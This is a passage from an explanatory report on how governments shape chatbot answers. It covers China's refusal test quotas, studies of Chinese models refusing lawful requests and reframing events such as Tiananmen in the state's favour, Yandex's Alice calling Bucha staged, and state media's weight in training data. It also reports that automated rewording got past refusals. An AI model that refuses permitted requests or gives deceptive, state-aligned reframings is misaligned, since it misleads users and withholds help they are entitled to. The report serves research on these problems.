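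The third set must cover China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that avoided every mention of politics would fail. To pass, the model has to discuss the political system without producing anything that harms the national image. Giving an approved account is the obvious way to do this.

These figures are minimums. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 report that the CAC expected companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that a model must refuse. About half of the questions to be refused concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Companies may still prepare far more questions than the standard requires.

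### New rules and campaigns

Regulators have kept adding to this system. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry visible or embedded labels, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Measures that took effect on 15 July 2026, translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), cover services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional exchange with the user. In the same month, China's economic planning agency called for faster progress on a general AI law that the country is working on, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

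The CAC also enforces the rules through campaigns. In a 2025 campaign, according to a CAC account quoted by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their blocking of "politically sensitive and pornographic content". Xinhua reported that in a 2026 campaign, the makers of four leading chatbots (Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot) tightened their review of training data and output. The stated targets that year were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, so the 2025 account is better evidence that regulators press companies on politics specifically.

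### How a company complies

ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* notes that generated text is harder to censor than a social media post because it is unpredictable. Companies therefore apply limits at several stages, and the standard sets requirements for each.

| Stage | What the company must do | Threshold in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Sample every source before and after collecting from it | Reject a source if over 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
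| Filtering training data | Remove such content using keywords, classifiers or manual checks | 96% of a manual sample and 98% of an automated one must pass |
| Post-training | Make safety a main measure of quality, for example by tuning the model on test questions | 90% of raw answers must be free of all 31 risks |
| Refusals | Test the model on both refusal sets | Refuse at least 95% of one and at most 5% of the other |
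| Running the service | Screen what users type, employ monitors and suspend repeat offenders | No fixed number; staffing must suit the size of the service |

A question about Liu Xiaobo shows how the stages could work together. The Chinese government imprisoned Liu, who won the Nobel Peace Prize after calling for an end to one-party rule. A company could remove pages that name him from the pre-training data, so the model would learn little about him. In post-training, it could reward the model for declining to discuss him. In the finished app, a filter could catch his name in the question or the answer.

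At the first stage, companies also choose which data to include. Under the standard, they are to combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, and material from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan counts as foreign. Ball and Hackemann report that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has created a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models.

Post-training depends on people who write and check examples of safe answers. The company must train and test these workers, and a reviewer must approve every safety example. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 terms for keyword screening and update it at least once a week.

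### Why the app and the downloaded model differ

DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, release some of their models as open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machine. A downloaded copy comes without the official app's system prompt, input checks, output filter or rules for suspending accounts, so it may give an answer that the app would cut off.

In manual tests of consumer apps, Pan and Xu found censorship of single replies, whole conversations and accounts. After certain questions, Ernie Bot suggested changing the subject, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history. A downloaded model cannot remove a conversation from the history by itself, because the app keeps the history.

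The downloadable model also has limits. The 90% threshold applies to what the model writes before any other software processes it, so a company cannot pass by putting a strict filter on an unrestricted model. It has to train some of the limits into the weights, which every copy includes. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research by Naseh and colleagues that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights, not just in the company's online service.

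Pan and Xu queried models through APIs, so their results may understate the censorship people encounter in Chinese apps. Conversely, a user abroad who sees the DeepSeek app delete an answer may wrongly assume that every product built on DeepSeek would do the same.

### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four were Chinese models: BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, tested in 2023, and DeepSeek, tested in 2025. The other five were American, three from OpenAI's GPT series and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and in English, but tested Ernie Bot only in Chinese.

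When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were in the same range as the GPT models, at about 8%.

The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question, as when a model replied that no official information identified the dissident Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Some left out the main point. One answer about internet censorship, for example, described the government managing the internet "in accordance with the law". Others were made up, like a Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

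The limits can affect people who have no interest in politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall. They suspect it refused because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

A high refusal rate could simply mean that a model is cautious. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models to find out what Chinese models are cautious about. Four were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four were American, and two were small open-weight models, one from each country. The main experiment used 216 political requests, all for lawful and peaceful activities. The wording stayed the same while the setting changed between China, a foreign democracy and an invented place.

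The Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, but only 24% of those set abroad and 29% of those in invented places. Kimi gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The requests also varied in whether they supported the government and whether they involved organising other people, and organising had the larger effect on refusals. Chinese models refused 60% of requests to mobilise people and 33% of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people even in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors allowed much criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people. The models allowed less criticism than the censors did, however, refusing 42% of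 requests that opposed the government without involving anyone else.

In another test, comparing political requests with other harmful ones, Liu and colleagues found no reliable evidence that Chinese models as a group were especially strict about politics. The estimated difference was 18 percentage points, but it disappeared when they excluded the two most permissive American models. The experiment that changes only the setting is more convincing because it compares each model with itself.

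When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models' extra refusals for requests set in China fell from about 62 points to about 20. But 23% of the political answers in Chinese avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. These answers directed the user to official channels or gave heavily qualified help. Counting them as unhelpful narrowed the difference between the languages but did not remove it.

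### From refusal to reframing

Yang and colleagues studied a less visible limit in models that can read images. They tested seven Chinese models and two foreign ones, Pixtral from the French company Mistral and a version of Meta's Llama. The main set contained 200 pictures, most of politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, Xinjiang and Taiwan. The models described the pictures in Chinese and English, and in some tests received only the subject's name instead of a picture. The tests produced 21,708 answers.

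Two AI judges decided separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it advanced the Chinese government's account. This report calls the second behaviour reframing. For example, one model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". Another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

The most striking results came from four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen.

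| Model | Release | Refused | Reframed in the government's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The later models would have looked more open in a test that counted only refusals. The standard penalises a model for refusing questions about China's history and political system, which gives Alibaba a reason to reduce refusals, but Yang and colleagues did not test that explanation. The models also differed in size, and the last had a new architecture, so the trend cannot be attributed to a change in policy.

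Across the nine models, reframing appeared in 16% of answers to Chinese prompts and 6% of answers to English ones. The Chinese models reframed more often than the foreign ones, 12.9% against 4.0%, but the size of the gap depended on the judge. The Chinese models' rate was three times as high according to one AI judge, but about 1.6 times as high according to the other AI judge and a panel of three human experts. With only two foreign models in the comparison, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

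Reframing is hard even for people to judge, and the human experts agreed with one another much less about it than about refusals. The judges marked two different kinds of answer as reframing: one falsely called the tanks at Tiananmen a parade, and another took a side in a dispute about sovereignty by calling the flag of the Republic of China "a flag of Taiwan Province". The judges seem to have been cautious overall, since they caught fewer than half of the cases that a majority of the experts identified.

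Models reframed most often when given only a subject's name, doing so in 36.5% of answers and refusing in 25%. With a picture of the same subjects, they reframed in 9.8%. The picture may have kept some answers closer to the facts, but in other cases the model probably did not recognise the person or event and so had nothing to reframe.

### Why reframing is harder to notice

A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can rephrase the question, try another chatbot or look the subject up. A reframed answer gives no such warning. Someone who already knows what happened at Tiananmen will recognize that the parade is false, but a student asking about the photograph for the first time has no reason to doubt the answer.

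Longer answers can make the problem worse because they look more helpful and leave more room for a false or loaded description among accurate details. A typical answer from the oldest Qwen model in the test was about 200 Chinese or English characters long, compared with about 800 for the newest.

Automated checks also miss most reframed answers. A search for typical refusal phrases, such as apologies, caught 73% of the refusals in the study but under 5% of the reframed answers. China's labelling rules don't help either, because the label identifies the text as AI-produced but doesn't disclose that a company limited what it could contain.

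Yang and colleagues did not test whether people notice reframing, so this part of their argument rests on reasoning and on other research into misinformation. One of their results also complicates it. About three quarters of the reframed answers from the newest Qwen model openly endorsed the government's position, up from about half in the oldest, and readers may find open praise easier to recognise than a subtle change of label.

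### Deliberate limits or censored text?

Some of these results could arise even if a company added no limits in post-training. Chinese censors have spent decades removing accounts of protests from the internet, and a model trained on what remains would know little about the protests. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) found evidence of censorship bias in every model it evaluated, including models from outside China.

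Pan and Xu tried to separate the effect of censored training text from that of limits the companies added by comparing refusals in Chinese and English. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, a Chinese model should refuse far more in Chinese than in English. It did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which points to the companies' limits. For image-reading models, however, language mattered about as much as the country of origin, so Yang and colleagues do not use the language comparison to rule out an effect of the training text.

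Both studies also compared sensitive subjects with harmless ones. The Chinese and American models that Pan and Xu tested behaved much more alike on 30 less sensitive questions. This rules out a general lack of skill as the main explanation. It is weaker evidence against censored training text as the explanation, because censors removed the most text on the subjects where the models did worst.

The form of an answer can also help show why the model gave it. A model trained on little text about Liu Xiaobo might well describe him as a Japanese scientist, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that sparse knowledge can cause such errors. A standard apology is harder to explain that way, because a model that lacks information tends to guess.

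The petition experiment largely avoids the problem of missing facts, because organising a petition in Shanghai takes much the same knowledge as organising one in Atlanta, and Kimi could help with petitions elsewhere. The models could also tell which requests involved organising people. When asked only to classify the requests, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled 95% of the political criticism as involving no mobilisation, although the Chinese models had refused many requests to help with that kind of criticism.

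Even this experiment cannot identify the cause. The American models also refused more often when a request was set in China (23% of the time, compared with almost never elsewhere), though no Chinese regulator had required it. They may have learned caution about Chinese politics from their training text, or from safety training meant to protect users. Liu and colleagues conclude that companies' fear of penalties, spillover from ordinary safety training and the content of the training data could all contribute.

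ChatGLM offers a rough comparison over time. The version Pan and Xu tested came out before the 2023 measures took effect, and it refused to answer far less often than the later Chinese models. But it also came from an academic project, whose priorities may have differed from a company's.

Researchers could learn more by testing the same model before and after post-training, or by reading a company's refusal questions and filtering rules. Even then, a gap in a Chinese model's training text may not be accidental, because the standard requires companies to filter their data. State censors may have removed the material years ago, the company may have filtered it out more recently, or both may have contributed.

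### Beijing's case for the rules

Chinese officials and academics justify these rules partly by the need for order. *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对* (杨, 李 and colleagues, 2026), a report from Renmin University in Beijing, warns of "information disorder" as machine-made content becomes harder to identify. It describes China's approach as a middle way between light American and strict European regulation. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (translated by Cowhig, 2026), an article in the party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, presents cybersecurity law as a way to protect the sound development of AI.

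The argument from social stability fits some of the results. Models often refuse to help people organise in support of the government, which suggests that the rules do not exist only to flatter it. The limits seem to reflect a concern about crowds, whatever the crowds want. That concern does not explain why models also refuse so many requests from individuals who want to express criticism. Liu and colleagues point out that these refusals also harm the government, which learns about local failures and grievances from public complaints.

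The limits may also deter curious students more than determined organisers, who could reword a refused request. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues used a program to reword political requests that models had refused, and the Chinese models then gave the requested help in 74.5% of cases. The test did not use the petitions from the main experiment, so the result may not apply to them.

The standard also has accuracy as a stated aim, and tells companies to reduce errors and bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Accuracy and mainstream perception can conflict, because where the media is censored, the mainstream perception of an event such as Tiananmen may be wrong. In the image study, reframing made answers less accurate. Among answers that failed the factual check, 57% of the reframed ones invented or relabelled facts, compared with 13% of the rest.

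The evidence on accuracy is mixed, though. Most answers in the image study failed the factual check because they left out details that the researchers expected, and the foreign models failed slightly more often than the Chinese ones. An inaccurate answer from a Chinese model therefore does not prove censorship. The accuracy argument fails on the sensitive subjects, where the rules give companies a reason to withhold or replace facts that their models could supply.

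The rules also imply, more than they state, that Chinese users need protection from foreign slant. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and under the standard developers are supposed to balance foreign data with domestic data. The worry is reasonable in principle, since American chatbots lean left on many political questions. Chinese users have as much reason as Americans to want a chatbot that treats competing views fairly.

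But the Chinese rules require loyalty to a set of values, whereas the US purchasing rules at least name neutrality as the goal. The American models that Pan and Xu tested were also not especially unreliable about China. They answered nearly every question, and the GPT models were completely wrong no more than 10% of the time. Foreign models do not consistently oppose Beijing's account either. Fortune (2026) reports that their training data also includes Chinese state media, and the two foreign models in the image study reframed 6.4% of their answers to Chinese prompts in the Chinese government's favour.

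## National chatbots in Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea

Like Chinese officials, many other governments worry about foreign chatbots and now want "sovereign AI", meaning models that they or domestic companies control. President Vladimir Putin has said that most platforms using AI are foreign and that Russia must develop its own, according to the Moscow university HSE. In Saudi Arabia, a state-owned company advertises a chatbot steeped in Islamic culture. South Korea's government has promised a free chatbot so that people will rely less on American services.

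| Chatbot | Who controls it | Rules that bear on its answers | Tests of its political answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat (Russia) | Sberbank, a state bank | Wartime censorship; a "traditional values" condition from 2027, with long exemptions | A large study of refusals and an informal check of slant |
| Alice (Russia) | Yandex, which belongs to Russian investors | The same | Seven questions about the war in Ukraine; a large study of refusals by a related model |
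| Humain Chat (Saudi Arabia) | The state's investment fund | Data protection law; prison for some online critics | None known |
| "AI for All" chatbot (South Korea) | The government, which promised it for the end of 2026 | Labels on AI content; stricter duties in ten sensitive fields | None known |

### Russia: silence, then the official account

Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, makes the chatbot Alice (Alisa in Russian). Yandex's Dutch parent sold its Russian business to a group of Russian investors in 2024 (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Russia's war in Ukraine*).

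In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of Putin's Human Rights Council, complained that Alice and a rival assistant from the social network VKontakte were dodging questions about the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk, two regions of eastern Ukraine, and about the killing of Ukrainian civilians in Bucha in 2022. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) reported that Fadeyev had also tried ChatGPT, expecting harsh propaganda, and found that it gave both sides' opinions.

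Alexander Kraynov, who led AI development at Yandex, answered that "avoiding the answer is the best thing we can do for now". According to a copy of the article on Nordot, he hinted that an answer the Kremlin considered wrong could bring criminal charges. The hint is the newspaper's interpretation, but Kraynov did say that the avoidance was deliberate. He said this two years before Russia had a law on AI models, so existing censorship was apparently enough to make the chatbot avoid answering.

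By January 2026, Alice was no longer declining to answer in Russian. For *I tested Russia's AI*, Samokhodskyi asked six chatbots seven questions about well-documented facts of the war, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Alice endorsed the Kremlin's account in six of its seven Russian answers and said that the Bucha massacre was staged. It refused to answer six of the seven questions in English. Nilsson-Julien reports that in Ukrainian it mostly refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers.

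Samokhodskyi also made a screen recording of Alice answering the Bucha question in English. Alice wrote that Russian forces were responsible, but a few seconds later a refusal replaced the text. In the refusal, according to the Lithuanian site Res Publica, Alice wrote that on some topics "it's better to stay silent". The recording is strong evidence of an output filter, since the model had already written the correct answer.

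The false answers in Russian stayed on the screen, so the filter does not explain them. Yandex may have trained the model to give them, or the model may have learned them from Russian text full of state media. It may also have taken them from Yandex's censored search results, if Alice was using those. DeepSeek adopted Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers, so some of the effect probably comes from the Russian text rather than from anyone at Yandex. But Alice's rate was much higher, at six out of seven, and Kraynov's remark shows that the company had thought about what it was safe to say.

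Seven questions are too few to support Samokhodskyi's claim that Alice is an "information weapon". Res Publica reports that two evaluators scored 126 responses, which works out to one per chatbot for each question and language, so the test doesn't show how much the replies vary by chance. Still, the change since 2024 resembles the move from refusal to reframing in Alibaba's image-reading models. Fadeyev had wanted Russian chatbots to answer, though nobody has shown that his complaint had any effect.

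### Refusals, and a milder GigaChat

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of Russian models, examined refusals to discuss political figures. It analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models to the request "Tell me about" followed by a political figure's name, covering 2,371 people and the six official languages of the United Nations. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia. Both also gave identical stock replies to requests about different people, which points to a filter outside the model.

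That may well be censorship for a home audience, but censorship of that kind would not easily explain why YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish. Google's Gemini, with its usual safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, so a chatbot can avoid questions about politicians close to home even when no state owns the company behind it. Some of the refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person. Noels and colleagues caution that intent is often impossible to establish.

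The study also grouped people by birthplace, so its refusal rates do not show how either Russian model handles questions about Putin. It included no questions about the war, although Ynetnews' *Russia and Belarus unveil censored 'patriotic AI' to rival the West* reported that the Russian models had refused to discuss the war when the study tested them.

GigaChat's answers about the war have received much less attention than Alice's. *Iva's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes "a very quick check" of GigaChat 3 with 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia. Claude wrote the questions and judged the replies. In Russian, GigaChat refused three questions and leaned toward the Russian position on three more. Qwen favoured the Communist Party in 19 of its 21 answers to a similar set of questions about China.

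This evidence is weak because it comes from one person and one AI judge. Iva ran the downloadable model, without any filters Sberbank applies to its own service. The stock replies that Noels and colleagues found suggest that Sberbank does apply some, so GigaChat's customers may get more refusals than Iva did. But the check doesn't support the idea that a state bank must have trained its model to repeat the official line.

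### "Traditional values" in the law of 2026

Russia's parliament has since written values into law. The State Duma, the lower house, passed an act on large AI models on 8 July 2026, and Putin signed it later that month, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The law covers models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

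The act creates two privileged kinds of model. A "sovereign" model must be entirely Russian, while a "national" one may include foreign components, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). Both must keep their data in Russia. They must also comply with the country's "traditional moral and spiritual values", in the words of Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). According to the law firm Denuo, the draft required verification of this compliance.

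In return, developers can train on state data and may get state support. The government can also require agencies and other sensitive sectors to use only these models. A company could ignore the values condition, but it would lose those customers.

The condition is vaguer than China's standard, which lists 31 risks and sets pass marks. According to T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, an early draft from March 2026 listed patriotism, "service to the Fatherland" and "historical memory" among the values, along with human rights and mercy, and required developers of sovereign models to reinforce them through fine-tuning. Officials revised the bill after companies objected. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) shows that the values condition survived the revision, but neither Meduza nor Xinhua mentions compulsory fine-tuning in its account of the final act.

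Much depends on rules that the government has to write. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) describes the act as a framework of just 13 articles, with the first detailed rules expected in autumn 2026. The requirements for sovereign and national models start on 1 March 2027, so the law doesn't explain the answers GigaChat and Alice have given so far. Both could also be exempt until September 2032, as existing systems are if they process and store their data in Russia.

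### Saudi Arabia: advertised values and untested politics

The Saudi state's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, the company behind Humain Chat. The chatbot launched on 25 August 2025, at first only in Saudi Arabia, and runs on a model called ALLaM 34B, according to Saudipedia's *HUMAIN Chat Application*. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, a government agency that also regulates technology, started the project before Humain took it over.

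According to The New Arab's *Halal-GPT* (2025), Humain advertises its chatbot as "fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage" and says the collection of Arabic text behind its model is one of the largest ever assembled. MENA Tech's *Humain Launches the First Saudi-Built Chatbot with Arabic and English Support* reports that the company designed the chatbot to reflect Saudi cultural identity. It understands several Arabic dialects, including Egyptian and Lebanese, and can search the web.

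None of this is a claim to political neutrality, and much of it would be useful to any Arabic speaker, such as a chatbot's ability to understand a question in Egyptian dialect or its knowledge of how families observe Ramadan. But "values" can cover both respect for religious practice and deference to the royal family, and Humain does not distinguish between the two in its published descriptions.

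Even the cultural claim is hard to check. Microsoft's *ALLaM 2 7b instruct*, which describes an earlier, smaller model in the same series, lists a test of 8,710 true-or-false questions called "Arabic Cultural Alignment". GPT-3.5, an American model, generated the questions, so a good score would show that ALLaM agrees with GPT-3.5 about Arab culture.

There appear to be no independent tests of how Humain Chat handles politics, including criticism of the monarchy. Gizmodo's *Saudi AI firm launches halal chatbot* relays an untested suggestion from Bloomberg that the chatbot may comply with government censorship requests because it originated in a state agency.

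The suspicion is reasonable. At the launch, the only legal duty Humain stressed was compliance with Saudi data protection rules, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. But Saudi courts punish online criticism severely. In May 2025 a court sentenced a British visitor, Ahmad al-Doush, to ten years in prison, reportedly over a deleted post about Sudan and his association with an exiled Saudi critic. *Freedom on the Net 2025*, by the American civil liberties monitor Freedom House, reports that his sentence was later reduced to eight years. Engineers who know of such cases don't need written instructions to make a chatbot avoid discussing the crown prince. This is an argument about incentives, but a tester could gather evidence in an afternoon by asking the chatbot the same critical questions about the Saudi and British royal families.

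### South Korea: a free rival to ChatGPT

In July 2026 South Korea's government promised a free general chatbot built on domestic technology, under a plan called "AI for All". It aimed to launch the chatbot by the end of the year, along with an agent that can carry out more complex tasks, according to *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune. About half of the country's 51 million people had used generative AI apps in February, and nearly 23 million had used ChatGPT.

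Officials say they want to spare people subscription fees and narrow the gap between those who can use AI and those who can't. Kim Yong-beom, the president's senior policy secretary, wrote that a free service would build up demand and data on Korean platforms and so help the domestic industry grow. He also expects the agent to help people find and apply for government services, which is close to the purpose of America.gov. The government plans to offer personal agents, starting in 2027, that help with savings, study and retirement.

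Nobody quoted in the report complains that ChatGPT is biased or promises that the Korean chatbot will be objective. The report does not name the companies that will build the chatbot or mention any safeguard on political content, such as a published system prompt or an outside body to hear complaints. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires labels on AI-generated content and stricter safety and transparency in ten sensitive fields. AFP's examples include loans, medical care and criminal investigations, but not politics.

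There is no evidence of steering here, but there has also been no test that could have detected it. Even though the government has no political motive to steer the chatbot in 2026, a later one might. A president facing an election or a scandal could try to influence a widely used chatbot, and a rule on steering would be easier to defend if it were written before the launch rather than during a scandal.

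### Vietnam, Thailand, Belarus and Iran

Ball and Hackemann list Vietnam, Thailand, Belarus and Iran, along with Russia, as places where governments intervene in AI or try to build models that fit their political agenda. They rely on Freedom House, which is more cautious. It has firm evidence of a political rule only for Vietnam, where its earlier research found that the AI framework requires chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive topics. In Thailand, which heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, a state agency released a model called Pathumma in early 2025 to "understand Thai context and culture". Freedom House considers that aim sensible but warns of "a clear risk" that such projects will confuse culture with censorship. Belarus and Russia announced a joint plan in June 2025 for AI based on "fundamental and traditional values"; Ynetnews adds that officials promised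 users "objective information" and protection from foreign manipulation. Iran's government announced a national AI platform in March 2025, and a scientist on the project said it would work even if the country lost its connection to the rest of the world. Freedom House's next annual report, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), describes how the authorities imposed such a cutoff on most Iranians for about 88 days from February 2026. In a shutdown like that, people could not check a national chatbot against a foreign one. For Thailand, Belarus and Iran, Freedom House describes plans and risks but reports no tests of chatbots' answers.

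### Does a state sponsor mean a steered chatbot?

State sponsorship alone is a poor predictor of a chatbot's slant. The available tests suggest that Yandex's Alice is more slanted than Sberbank's GigaChat, even though the state owns Sberbank and not Yandex. The tests used different questions and judges, and one bypassed the company's filters, so the ranking could easily change. But both companies work under the same censorship, which probably affects their chatbots' answers more than ownership does.

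South Korea's plan is the better counterexample in principle, because the government's stated reason for it has nothing to do with opinions. It would be convincing only if the finished chatbot answered questions about that government honestly.

Sponsorship still makes steering easier. The US government could change America.gov without passing a law or persuading a company, and the Saudi state could do the same with Humain Chat. Whether a government uses that power will depend partly on whether users can switch to another chatbot. Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister, said that to draw people away from foreign AI they already pay for, "we need to provide services that are even better". A Korean who notices an evasive answer can go back to ChatGPT. Russians have fewer alternatives because, according to Nilsson-Julien, sanctions and regulation have restricted Western chatbots in Russia.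 The restriction was not complete in January 2025, when Meduza's *Certain topics are temporarily restricted* (2025) noted that Russians reportedly preferred foreign chatbots to their own.

### National models as a cure for foreign slant

The best argument for national chatbots rests on the fact that a few American and Chinese companies train most of the leading models, so people in other countries get answers that reflect largely foreign text. Despite its warnings, Freedom House accepts that public money could produce models that handle local languages and cultures better. It mentions India's plan for open models that work in the country's many languages, and a $4 billion Brazilian programme meant to reflect national values. Both governments could pursue these aims without censorship.

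The foreign models don't have one fixed political slant to correct. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini judge twenty matched statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, and collected 67,200 scores. The same model assessed the war differently depending on the language of the question.

Complaints about American chatbots also conflict. Russian officials accuse them of manipulation, while Samokhodskyi accuses them of being too polite to Russia, because when he asked who "provoked" the conflict, some of them avoided the question by talking about different perspectives. On his seven questions they were 86% to 95% accurate and endorsed none of the Kremlin's claims. When Fadeyev used ChatGPT, it gave him a vague answer that presented both sides. A Russian model could fairly correct a Western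 lean on whether NATO should have expanded, but there was no lean to correct on who killed the civilians in Bucha, and Alice's Russian answer to that question was false.

Training a model for a particular nation may not move its answers in the expected direction. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared Google's open model Gemma 3 with three adaptations by other developers: Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian, and Saiga for Russian. For each of ten disputed narratives about Ukraine, such as the claim that its government is a Nazi regime, they made each model divide 100% between the internationally recognised account and the Russian one. They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, in both an analytical and a conversational style.

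On analytical questions in Russian, the Russian-oriented Saiga gave the recognised account an average of 78%, the unmodified Gemma gave it 70%, and Lapa, one of the two Ukrainian models, gave it 50.5%. On the "Nazi regime" claim, Saiga gave the recognised account 95% and Lapa gave it 30%. Both listed much the same facts, but Saiga labelled the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa treated them as a respectable school of history.

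Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's developers used mostly literary and everyday Ukrainian text, while Saiga's Russian text included journalism that rebuts these claims. This is a guess, because they did not inspect the training data. The percentages are also unreliable. In one answer, Gemma rated the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation "significantly stronger" but gave that view 35%. The models were also small and ran without a system prompt or filter, so the result is weak evidence about GigaChat or Alice. But it does undermine the assumption that a model adapted for a country will defend that country's view of events.

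A national model can also carry a foreign slant. Almost all of Russia's major AI systems are based on foreign models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), although an industry source told the Russian outlet RBC that Sberbank's model qualifies as sovereign. Denuo names Qwen and DeepSeek among the open models that Russian businesses build on, and under the new law a "national" model may also be built on such models. A Russian company that started from Qwen would inherit whatever Alibaba had trained the model to say about Tiananmen, and might not think to check for it.

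Noels and colleagues make a more modest case for national models. They argue that the world needs several chatbots with different outlooks, so that no company or government decides what everyone reads. This argument is more persuasive because it doesn't require any chatbot to be neutral. A Russian student could compare Alice's account of Bucha with ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's and notice that they disagree. But this works only where people can use more than one chatbot, and Russia's new law lets the government decide where only approved chatbots are allowed.

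## How states influence chatbots they do not own

A government whose national chatbot can't compete with ChatGPT may still be able to influence ChatGPT's answers without owning OpenAI or giving it orders. Language models learn from text on the public web. Many governments publish a great deal of that text and stop other people from publishing theirs. When a chatbot searches the web for an answer, it may find more text that governments published or allowed.

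This influence counts as steering only if someone intended it. A Chinese party newspaper can change a chatbot's answers even if its editors were thinking only of Chinese readers. Unintended influence is a less plausible explanation for Russian websites that publish huge numbers of articles but have almost no human readers.

### Why training data favours state media

AI companies take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive that held more than 250 billion web pages by February 2024. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature, why state outlets have an advantage in this archive. These outlets don't depend on readers' money, so they often publish without a paywall. Independent newspapers increasingly charge for access, and some, including the New York Times, are suing to stop AI companies from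 using their articles without payment. Governments also make many outlets repeat the same phrases, and models memorise repeated text more readily.

Censorship adds to the imbalance by removing opposing views. In 2023 Russia extended its ban on "LGBT propaganda", which in effect made it a crime to disagree in public with the state's position on LGBT rights. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that Russian web text on such subjects therefore reflects the law more than what Russians think. The model's developers filtered Russian text by topic before training, and believe they were the first to do so to counter propaganda.

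Independent publishers have also reduced their own share of training text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two large collections of training text for pages from state media. Their definition includes public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets. In the English collection, controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The sharpest rise began in late 2024, when pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold. Li and colleagues attribute this fall to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages.

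The rise to 93% is less alarming given that all state media together made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages. Li and colleagues also applied 2025 labels to every year, and their source had just reclassified the US agency behind Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

### Chinese state media in foreign models

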